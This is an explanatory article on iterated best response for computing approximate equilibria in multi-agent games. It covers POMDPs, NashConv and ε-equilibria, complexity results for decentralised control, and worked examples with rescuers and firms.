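# Iterated best response: computing approximate equilibria among many strategic agents

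## What is an equilibrium policy, and how is closeness to one measured?

Iterated best response is a method for finding approximate equilibria in games. In game theory, a game is any situation in which several decision-makers act and each one's payoff depends on what the others do, such as an auction, road traffic or poker. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per decision-maker, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own policy. Economists and computer scientists compute equilibria to predict how such situations turn out, or to find policies that do well against capable opponents. Iterated best response is used when equilibria are hard to compute because there are many decision-makers and each sees only part of what is going on.

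### One agent

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, or a program. At each step, the world is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The agent then receives a number called a *reward*, and the world moves to a new state whose probability depends on the old state and the action. If the agent can see the state, this is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations it could have. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". A policy covers situations that may never come up, so it specifies much more than a list of moves.

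In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. Instead, it receives *observations*, whose probabilities depend on the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing actions under these conditions. The central one is the *belief*, which is the probability the agent assigns to each state given all its past observations and actions.

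Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a rescue problem small enough to do by hand. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and a rescuer gets a signal that points to the correct door with probability 0.8. Before the signal, the rescuer's belief in "left" is 0.5. After a left signal it is 0.8. A second, independent left signal would raise it to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), about 0.94. The general rule for updating a belief $b$ after action $a$ and observation $o$ is

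$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

where $T$ gives the odds of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, $Z$ gives the odds of the observation in the new state, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one. The victim stays put, so in the rescue problem the sum just returns the old belief and only $Z$ does any work.

A single agent needs to remember only its belief. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same choices are optimal from then on, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs.

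### Several agents

Now send in a second rescuer. Each gets a private signal and each must enter a door. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one, and they pay a penalty if they split up. The general model for such problems is the *partially observable stochastic game*, which some authors call a partially observable Markov game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of parts:

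$$\langle I,\; S,\; b_0,\; \{A_i\},\; \{O_i\},\; P,\; \{R_i\} \rangle$$

- $I$ is the set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$. Here there are two.
- $S$ is the set of states: victim on the left, victim on the right.
- $b_0$ gives the odds of each state at the start, here one half each.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A *joint action* $\vec a$ contains one action from every agent.
- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ may receive, here a left or a right signal, which arrives before the choice of door. A *joint observation* $\vec o$ contains one from every agent.
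- $P(s', \vec o \mid s, \vec a)$ is the probability that joint action $\vec a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces the joint observation $\vec o$.
- $R_i(s, \vec a)$ is agent $i$'s reward, which depends on everybody's actions.

At each stage, all agents act simultaneously, and each then receives its own reward and observation. The number of stages is the *horizon*. Each agent tries to maximize its own total reward. If $I$ contains only one agent, the model is a POMDP.

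A rescuer receives one of two signals and chooses one of two doors, so there are four policies that involve no chance: always choose left, always choose right, follow the signal, or do the opposite of the signal.

A simple belief is no longer enough once there is a second agent. One rescuer with both signals could reach 0.94. Two rescuers with one signal each can reach only 0.8, and each also has to guess which door the other will take, which depends on a signal that only the other received. *State Uncertainty*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook on decision-making, describes the resulting regress, in which each agent has to reason about the others' reasoning about each other, and so on.

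The regress stops if the other agents' policies are fixed and known. The remaining agent can then treat the other agents as part of the environment and their private observations as additional hidden state. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm to the remaining agent's problem.

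### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all the others, and $\pi$ for the whole set. Let $U_i(\pi)$ be the total reward agent $i$ can expect when everyone follows $\pi$. A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the most while the others' policies stay fixed:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

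There may be several, if policies tie.

Suppose the second rescuer always enters the left door and splitting up loses 2 points. After a left signal, the first rescuer expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from going left. After a right signal, going left has an expected score of −6, while going right scores −2. The best response is therefore to follow the signal, which averages 2 points, while always going left averages 0. If splitting up loses 20 points instead, the rescuer has the same information, but the best response is to go left whatever the signal, because −6 is better than −20.

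A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest.

A *pure* policy specifies one action for each thing the agent may have observed. A *mixed* policy assigns probabilities to several pure policies. An agent could also randomise separately at each step, but Bernstein and colleagues note that agents that remember everything they have seen and done can reproduce any such policy as a mix of pure ones. An agent never needs to mix in order to best respond, because a mixed policy's expected reward is a weighted average of its pure policies' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. An equilibrium, however, may require agents to mix.

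In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In each of the four pure combinations, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pure pair is an equilibrium. If the first player shows heads with probability $p$, the second expects $1 - 2p$ from heads and $2p - 1$ from tails. One of these is positive unless $p$ is exactly one half, so the second player can exploit any uneven mix. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the only equilibrium has both players mixing evenly, with an expected payoff of 0.

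Once players may mix, every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, a result of Nash's that *Multiagent Reasoning*, a chapter of the same textbook, takes as its starting point. It carries over to partially observable stochastic games with a finite horizon, since one can rewrite such a game as a single simultaneous choice among whole policies. (The list of policies is usually far too long to write out.)

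A game can have more than one equilibrium, and their payoffs can differ a lot. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard example of two people who want to spend an evening together but disagree about where. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the football, and zero if they go to different places. Both outings are equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which they often go to different places and average two thirds each, which is worse for both than either outing. So even if we know that the policies reached an equilibrium, we know little about how well anyone did.

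### Measuring the distance

Computed policies rarely satisfy the equilibrium condition exactly, so one needs to know by how much they miss. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) set out the usual measures in *OpenSpiel*, the description of a software library for research on games. They start from the *deviation gain*, which is how much one agent would gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

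$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi)$$

This is never negative, and it is zero when the agent is already best responding. A Nash equilibrium has $\delta_i(\pi) = 0$ for every agent. An *ε-equilibrium* has $\delta_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon$ for every agent, so nobody can gain more than ε alone. *NashConv* adds the gains up:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i} \delta_i(\pi)$$

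It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is Row's best response either way, and by symmetry Column's too, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. At mutual cooperation, each player earns 3 but could earn 5 by defecting alone. Each player's deviation gain is therefore 2, and the two gains sum to a NashConv of 4.

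The same calculation applies to mixed policies. If Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.25, Row's expected payoff is 1.375. Defecting would earn Row 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, a gain of 0.625. Column's expected payoff is 2.625, and defecting would earn 3, a gain of 0.375. NashConv is the sum of the two gains, 1.

| Row | Column | Payoffs | Deviation gains | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
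| cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| cooperates half the time | cooperates a quarter of the time | 1.375, 2.625 | 0.625, 0.375 | 1 |

The outcome with the highest NashConv also has the highest total payoff. NashConv measures the agents' incentive to change their policies, not whether the outcome is good for them.

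### Why ε and NashConv are different numbers

With two players, the sum of the deviation gains is at most twice the largest gain, but with many agents it can be many times larger. Suppose 20 agents could each gain 0.05 by switching policies. This is a 0.05-equilibrium because no agent can gain more than 0.05, but its NashConv, the sum of the gains, is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0.

Now suppose that one agent could gain 1.0 and the other nineteen nothing. NashConv is again 1.0, but this is only a 1.0-equilibrium, and one agent has a strong reason to leave it. Dividing by the number of agents does not distinguish the two cases, since the average gain is 0.05 in both. In general, NashConv is at least the largest single gain and at most $n$ times that gain. *Score-Based Equilibrium Learning in Multi-Player Finite Games with Imperfect Information* (2023) gives the upper limit, which the example with 20 equal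 gains reaches. Reports on large games should give both the largest gain and the sum.

A related term, *exploitability*, is how much an opponent that best responds can gain against a policy. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it equals NashConv up to a constant factor, but definitions differ on the factor. OpenSpiel divides NashConv by the number of players, while Lanctot and colleagues (2017) use the word for the undivided sum. Published figures can therefore differ by a factor of two for identical policies.

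All of these measures are in units of payoff, so a gain of 0.05 is small if payoffs run to 100 and large if they run to 0.1. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) derives a bound on the error in NashConv when the payoffs are estimates. A crude version is easy to derive. If every estimate is within η of the true payoff, each deviation gain can be off by up to 2η because it is the difference between two estimates, so NashConv, which sums the gains over n agents, can be off by up to $2n\eta$. For 20 agents and an η of 0.01, that is 0.4.

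A small ε also does not mean that payoffs are close to equilibrium payoffs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, makes this point with a two-by-two game, and the following game behaves the same way. The first player chooses A or B and the second chooses C or D. Both players get 50 at (A, C), 0 at (A, D) and 1 at (B, D), while at (B, C) the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. The only equilibrium is (A, C). At (B, D), the first player would lose by switching and the second would gain only 1, so (B, D) is a 1-equilibrium, but each player gets only a fiftieth of the equilibrium payoff.

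### Teams with a common reward

The two rescuers always receive the same score. A partially observable stochastic game in which all agents share one reward function is a *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formally defines it by keeping the same tuple and adding the condition $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$. Bernstein and colleagues test their algorithm on a Dec-POMDP in which two radio nodes share a channel. Messages collide if both nodes transmit at once, and both nodes receive a reward of 1 for every message that gets through.

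When agents share a reward, the solution is the set of policies with the highest common total. Agents with different rewards generally have no single set of policies that is best for all of them. When the penalty for splitting up is 2, Garrido-Merchán finds that the rescuers do best by both following their signals, for an expected 5.36, compared with 6 for a planner who could see both signals. When the penalty is 20, they do best by ignoring the signals and agreeing on a door in advance, which averages 0, while following the signals averages −0.4.

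A team's best set of policies is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that gained by deviating would raise the shared reward, which is already at its maximum. But a Nash equilibrium is not always the team's best set of policies. Suppose two teammates each choose 0 or 1, and share a reward of 0 if both choose 0, 100 if both choose 1, and −10 if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since either teammate switching alone would lower the reward from 0 to −10. Its NashConv is zero, even though the teammates have no conflict of interest and would get 100 more points if both chose 1.

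Iterated best response searches for an equilibrium by fixing every agent's policy except one and solving the resulting single-agent problem. It repeats this for other agents until the policies stop changing.

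## Why can the equilibrium not be computed directly?

A direct method would solve for everyone's policy at once. This is easy in the rescue problem because each rescuer has only four deterministic policies, which leaves 16 pairs to check. In larger games, the number of states grows with the number of agents, and the number of histories grows with time. Better algorithms can avoid listing all of these, but complexity theorists have strong evidence that no algorithm is fast on every instance, and they have proved it for teams.

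### States multiply with agents

Economists met this problem in models of competing firms. In Ericson and Pakes's 1995 model, each firm has a state, a whole number that represents something like product quality or capacity. In every period, each firm learns how much it could get by selling the business, and then either leaves the industry or stays and invests. Investment may raise the firm's state, and new firms may enter. A firm's profit depends on its own state and on its competitors' states, which it can observe. Economists have used such models to study mergers, advertising and research spending.

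A policy in this model has to give a decision for every situation the industry could be in. With 20 firms and 40 possible states each, there are $40^{20}$ situations, or about $1.1 \times 10^{32}$, if we tell the firms apart. But a firm does not care which competitor has the best product, only how many competitors do. The *industry state* is therefore a list of how many firms are at each level. To count the possible lists, draw the firms as 20 stars in a row and separate the 40 levels with 39 bars. Each way of choosing which of the 59 positions hold stars gives one industry state, so there are

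$$\binom{59}{20} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{15}$$

of them, or "quadrillions", as Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010), in *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, put it.

| Firms (40 states each) | Industry states, firms interchangeable | Industry states, firms told apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 820 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 8.1 million | 4.1 billion |
| 10 | 8.2 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10³² |

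Standard algorithms for these models repeatedly update every industry state. At a billion updates per second, a single pass over the states in the last row would take about a month, even with interchangeable firms.

Storing a strategy can also take too much memory. Farias, Saure and Weintraub (2011), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Solving Dynamic Oligopoly Models*, estimate that with 30 firms and 20 states per firm, storing one strategy would take more than two million gigabytes. A rough check gives the same order of magnitude. A firm's 29 competitors can be distributed over the 20 states in about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ ways, and the firm itself can be in any of the 20 states, so the table has about $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At eight bytes each, these take 1.8 million gigabytes, and entries for industries with fewer than 30 firms add to that total.

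As a result, economists could usually solve these models only for about two to six firms, far fewer than many real industries have. Weintraub and colleagues doubt that exact computation will ever be feasible for most models of practical interest. They instead have each firm respond to a long-run average of the industry. Farias and colleagues repeatedly compute approximate best responses.

### Histories multiply with time

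The firms can see the industry state, but agents that see only part of the situation have to base their actions on everything they have observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows quickly.

Suppose an agent has two actions, receives one of two observations after each action, and acts five times. It has seen nothing before its first action, one of two observations before its second, one of four sequences before its third, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions for each, so there are $2^{31}$ policies, and two such agents have $2^{62}$ pairs of policies. (The agent's own past actions add nothing to the count, since the policy and the observations determine them.)

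| Steps | Histories | Policies per agent | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would need about 146 years for five steps, and about $3 \times 10^{21}$ years for six. With $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and $T$ steps, the number of policies per agent is

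$$|A|^{(|O|^T - 1)/(|O| - 1)}$$

for two or more observations. The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent, so faster computers hardly help. Mixed policies make things worse, because there are infinitely many ways to mix.

A single agent has just as many policies but does not need to list them, because many histories lead to the same belief. If one rescuer hears five independent signals before choosing a door, there are 32 possible sequences but only six possible beliefs, since only the number of signals pointing left matters. This shortcut does not work when we choose both rescuers' policies at once, because the value of a door then depends on which door the other rescuer will enter after each of their own histories, and we have not decided that yet.

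### How to measure difficulty

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A navigation program, for example, finds the shortest route between two cities without trying every possible route. Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem, whatever the method, grows with the length of the problem's description.

The theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. To fit this mould, "find the best pair of policies" becomes "is there a pair of policies with an expected total reward of at least $K$?" Finding the best pair is at least as hard as answering that. The main classes of problems are:

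- P: an algorithm can answer the question in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP: an algorithm can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies the right hint.
- PSPACE: an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: an algorithm can answer in exponential time, such as $2^n$ steps for an input of length $n$.
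- NEXP: an algorithm can confirm a "yes" in exponential time if someone supplies the right hint, which may itself be exponentially long.

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post for newcomers to the field, illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given 300 names, anyone can check the friendships quickly, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all groups.

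Each class contains the ones listed before it. Whether NP is larger than P was still an open question in December 2026, but mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and hence than NEXP.

A problem is *hard* for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it. A fast algorithm for the hard problem would then give a fast way to solve every problem in the class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is *complete* for that class.

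### Two cooperating agents

The central result on teams comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, in which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard, even with only two agents. The problem is NEXP-complete if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, as most theorists believe, even exponential time is not enough in the worst case.

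The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle specifies the size of a square board, a set of tile types, which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and which type must go in one corner. The question is whether one can fill the board without breaking these rules. This problem is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify an enormous board. Eleven binary digits are enough for a board of 1,024 by 1,024, which has over a million squares, and each further digit quadruples the number of squares.

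In the game, the agents have to convince a referee that they know a valid tiling. The referee is just the rules of the game, and it asks each agent about one square:

1. *Select.* The game draws one bit position in each agent's address, along with the value of that bit. It will remember only these two bits. Each agent sees the bit kept from the other's address but does not know which of its own bits the game kept.
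2. *Generate.* The game reveals a random address to each agent, bit by bit, and forgets all the other bits.
3. *Query.* Each agent names a tile for its square.
4. *Echo.* Each agent repeats its address bit by bit. The team loses a point if an agent gets its remembered bit wrong. As the bits come in, the game works out whether the two squares are identical, adjacent or neither.
5. *Test.* The team loses a point if the answers clash, for example if the agents named different tiles for the same square or a forbidden pair for adjacent squares.

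If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on one in advance and never lose a point. If none exists, any pair of policies breaks a rule for some pair of addresses. Every pair of addresses can come up, so the expected score is below zero. Deciding whether the team can achieve an expected score of zero therefore also decides whether a valid tiling exists.

The echo phase keeps the game small. A state that recorded both addresses would need about a trillion values for the 1,024-by-1,024 board, and an efficient translation cannot produce a game that large. With the echo, the number of states stays manageable and the game lasts only 44 steps. It also matters that the agents name their tiles before anything reveals whether their squares are adjacent.

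Each agent must also be unaware of the other's square. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explains that an agent who knew both could fake a tiling. If asked about the same square twice, it could give the same arbitrary answer both times. Two agents who cannot compare questions need answers that fit together across the entire board, so a pair of good policies has to contain a complete tiling.

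The tiling game leaves open whether a slightly worse policy would be easier to compute. Suppose that the best tiling of the large board breaks a single rule, at one pair of adjacent squares. The agents lose a point only if the game asks about exactly that pair, which has a probability of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. It is hard to tell this apart from a perfect score, but hardly anyone would need to. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) reports that Rabinovich and colleagues settled the question in 2003 by showing that even approximating the best joint policy remains in the NEXP range of difficulty.

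Some restrictions on the game make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid without being able to see each other. If neither robot's actions affect where the other ends up or what it observes, the robots interact only through their shared reward. Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, report that the problem is then NP-complete, provided that the robots' observations together reveal the full state. If the rewards are also separable, the problem splits into independent single-agent problems, which are in P. But if the robots can push the same obstacle, they affect each other's movements and neither result applies. Allen and Zilberstein proved that separating only the rewards leaves the problem NEXP-complete.

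All these results concern the *best* joint policy. A team may also have worse equilibria, as in the example with payoffs of 0 and 100, and these can be easier to find. So Bernstein and colleagues' theorem does not show that finding *some* equilibrium of a team game is NEXP-hard.

### Competing teams

In 2008, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied whether one of two opposing teams has policies that guarantee each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. According to Allen, they showed that this problem is complete for the class NEXP<sup>NP</sup> if each team has at least two members. This class contains the problems that a NEXP algorithm could solve if it could also get the answer to any NP problem in a single step.

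For a single cooperative team, it is enough to guess a joint policy and check its value. When two teams compete, one has to guess the first team's policies and then check that no reply by the second team defeats them. The proof needs two members per team for the same reason that the tiling game needs two agents, and it leaves open whether the problem is easier for smaller teams.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's question is also strict, because it includes opponents who would ruin themselves to hurt the first team. Allen relaxed it so that the first team needs a positive expected reward only when the second team has one too. The relaxed problem is still complete for the same class, this time for teams of any size. Neither version is about finding a Nash equilibrium, but people often want a policy for a competitive game to come with a guarantee against every opponent.

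### Finding any Nash equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one is difficult. When *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) surveyed the subject, nobody knew how difficult. Later work settled the question using a complexity class called PPAD.

PPAD contains search problems in which a simple argument guarantees a solution without showing where it is. The standard example is a network of one-way links in which every point has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. We know one end of a line and have to find any other end. There must be one, because every line has two ends. But a short program describes the links, so the network can have exponentially many points, and following the line from the known end may take exponentially many steps.

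Finding a Nash equilibrium to high precision is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Conflict alone does not make the problem hard, since polynomial-time algorithms exist for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NEXP-completeness, because nobody has proved that PPAD problems lie outside P.

What about ε-equilibria? Assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so that any set of policies is trivially a 1-equilibrium. For two players with $N$ actions each, a known algorithm tries all mixes that spread their weight over a small number of actions, roughly $\log(N)/\varepsilon^2$. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that this is close to the best possible. Any algorithm needs a time of about

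$$N^{(\log (N)/\varepsilon^2)^{1-o(1)}}$$

as long as ε is well above $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a term that shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Halving ε thus makes the exponent roughly four times as large. The result rests on two conjectures about PPAD, one of which OpenAI proved in 2026.

With more players, the guarantees get worse. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best ε that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee, which is about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three, and approaches the trivial value of 1 as the number of players grows. The paper then shows that, if the remaining conjecture holds, for any fixed ε below 1 there is some number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes more than polynomial time. The problem stays hard even if some fixed fraction of the players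 may have larger deviation gains, or if only the average gain (NashConv divided by the number of players) has to be low.

The remaining conjecture, PPAD-ETH, is that finding the end of a line takes roughly exponential time. It resembles the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a similar conjecture about checking whether a logical formula can be true, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists some of the many hardness results that relied on ETH. The results on equilibria still hold. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms remove only logarithmic factors from the exponent, and PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of that size. The NEXP results never depended on either hypothesis.

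Often one wants a *good* equilibrium, which is even harder to find. Conitzer and Sandholm show how to turn any logical formula into a two-player game with a safe default action. Both players choosing the default is always an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 for each. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, there is also an equilibrium with a payoff of 1 for each player. Otherwise, the default equilibrium is the only one. Deciding whether a better equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard, even when one equilibrium is already known.

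These results give running time as a function of the size of the complete payoff table, which is often the bigger obstacle. For 20 agents with two actions each, the table contains 21 million numbers. For two agents who act five times under partial observation, it has $2^{62}$ cells, one for each pair of policies, so even a polynomial-time algorithm would be of little use.

### What fixing the other policies buys

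Once the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a POMDP. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this reduction is exact only while those policies stay fixed, so it fails if the other agents are still learning.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. To find the best action after some history, an algorithm can try each action, consider each observation that might follow, work out the best continuation in the same way, and average the results. This needs little memory, because the algorithm can explore one branch at a time, reuse the memory for the next, and never write down a whole policy. It still takes exponential time, because there are exponentially many branches. The method fails with two undecided agents. An agent must act identically in branches that look the same to it, so the algorithm cannot solve the branches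 separately.

Moving from NEXP to PSPACE is a real gain, but POMDPs are still hard to solve. Fully observable MDPs are in P, and most theorists expect PSPACE to be far larger than P. Allen also cites a proof that POMDPs cannot be approximated in general.

The POMDP can also be very large, because its hidden state has to include whatever the other agents' policies depend on. In the example with two observations, each other agent has one of 16 possible histories by the fifth step. One other agent therefore multiplies the number of hidden states by up to 16, and 19 of them multiply it by up to $16^{19}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$. The factor is much smaller if the others' policies use little memory, for example if they respond only to their latest observation.

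With an infinite horizon, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can correctly determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given reward. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999 for several ways of adding up rewards. Bernstein and colleagues note that the result also holds for teams, since a POMDP is a team problem with one agent.

Undecidability matters less in practice because most applications discount future rewards. If each step's reward is at most 1 in size and is weighted 5% less than the one before, all rewards after step 200 add up to less than 0.001. One can therefore cut the problem off there and solve a finite one, although 200 steps is still a very long horizon for an exact method.

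### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but it does not show how common the slow instances are. The games in the tiling proof exist only to encode puzzles, and nobody has shown that robot teams or markets resemble them.

Experience with NP-complete problems is encouraging. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that modern tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of problems such as planning a salesman's tour, and that NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. There is less evidence for decentralised control. Allen and Zilberstein mention some experiments suggesting that the problem is easier on average for teams with limited interactions, but they prove that it is still NEXP-complete in the worst case for two such kinds of team.

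Complexity results also describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, and may mean little at the sizes people work with. The algorithm that refuted ETH is an extreme case. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Similarly, a NEXP-complete problem can still be quick to solve for two agents and three steps, where there are only 16,384 pairs of policies.

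The state and history counts, by contrast, do not depend on an industry's economics. Every industry with 20 interchangeable firms and 40 levels has $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ industry states. But these counts only rule out methods that store or visit every state or history. If good policies depend on a few features of the industry, a much shorter description may be enough. Farias and colleagues found that such a description worked in the models they tested. Their program took minutes to hours with tens of firms, and it came close to the true equilibrium in industries small enough to solve exactly.

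## How does the basic loop work?

Iterated best response repeats five steps:

1. Choose a starting policy for every agent.
2. Choose which agents will update in this round.
3. For each of these agents, hold the other agents' policies fixed and compute a best response to them.
4. Replace the agent's old policy with the best response, or move part of the way towards it.
5. Stop if no agent can gain by changing its policy, or after a set number of rounds. Otherwise return to step 2.

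If the loop stops because no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In practice, one stops at an ε-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than some small ε this way. Stopping because the rounds have run out guarantees neither. In *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022) plan flights for drones that have to swap places without colliding. They stop the loop after 10 rounds because the policies had usually settled by then.

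Step 4 needs a rule for ties. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, heads, tails and every mix of the two earn 0 on average, so a solver may return "always heads". That is a best response, but a player who adopts it leaves the equilibrium. The simplest rule is to keep the old policy unless the new one is strictly better.

### The problem that one agent solves

In step 3, an agent must predict the others' actions, which depend on what they have seen. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) therefore includes the others' private histories in the hidden state. Let $h_j$ be the list of everything agent $j$ has done and observed so far, and $h_{-i}$ the histories of all agents except $i$. The hidden state of agent $i$'s problem is the pair $(s, h_{-i})$. Agent $i$'s actions and observations are unchanged.

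At each step, agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$. The others pick the actions $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})$, which is the product of their individual probabilities because they randomise independently. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \vec a)$, and the agents receive the joint observation $\vec o = (o_i, o_{-i})$ with probability $Z(\vec o \mid s', \vec a)$. Finally, each of the others adds its own action and observation to its history, which gives $h'_{-i}$. The probability of reaching the new hidden state is

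$$\bar T(s', h'_{-i} \mid s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; T(s' \mid s, \vec a) \sum_{o_i} Z(o_i, o_{-i} \mid s', \vec a)$$

The sum is there because the hidden state does not record what agent $i$ observes. The probability that agent $i$ observes $o_i$ in this new state is

$$\bar Z(o_i \mid s', h'_{-i}, a_i) = \frac{Z(o_i, o_{-i} \mid s', \vec a)}{\sum_{o'_i} Z(o'_i, o_{-i} \mid s', \vec a)}$$

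This depends on the others' observations because they may be correlated with agent $i$'s, for example if two agents hear the same noise. The expected reward is

$$\bar R(s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

At the start all histories are empty, so the initial belief is the game's $b_0$. Together these parts make an ordinary POMDP, so any POMDP solver can work on it. Agent $i$'s belief now covers what the other agents have seen as well as the state of the world.

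In the rescue problem, suppose that the second rescuer follows the signal, and that splitting up loses 2 points. The hidden state is the victim's location together with the second rescuer's signal. If the first rescuer gets a left signal, the belief and the scores are:

| Victim | Second rescuer's signal | Probability | Score for going left | Score for going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.64 | 10 | −2 |
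| left | right | 0.16 | −2 | −10 |
| right | left | 0.04 | −10 | −2 |
| right | right | 0.16 | −2 | 10 |
| Expected score | | | 5.36 | −1.36 |

The first rescuer should go left after a left signal and, by symmetry, right after a right signal. Following the signal is therefore a best response to a partner who follows the signal.

The other agents' policies can be any rules that turn histories into action probabilities. Oliehoek and colleagues note that this includes learning algorithms. If we know how a program learns, we can predict from its history how it will act next, so the learning rule counts as a fixed policy.

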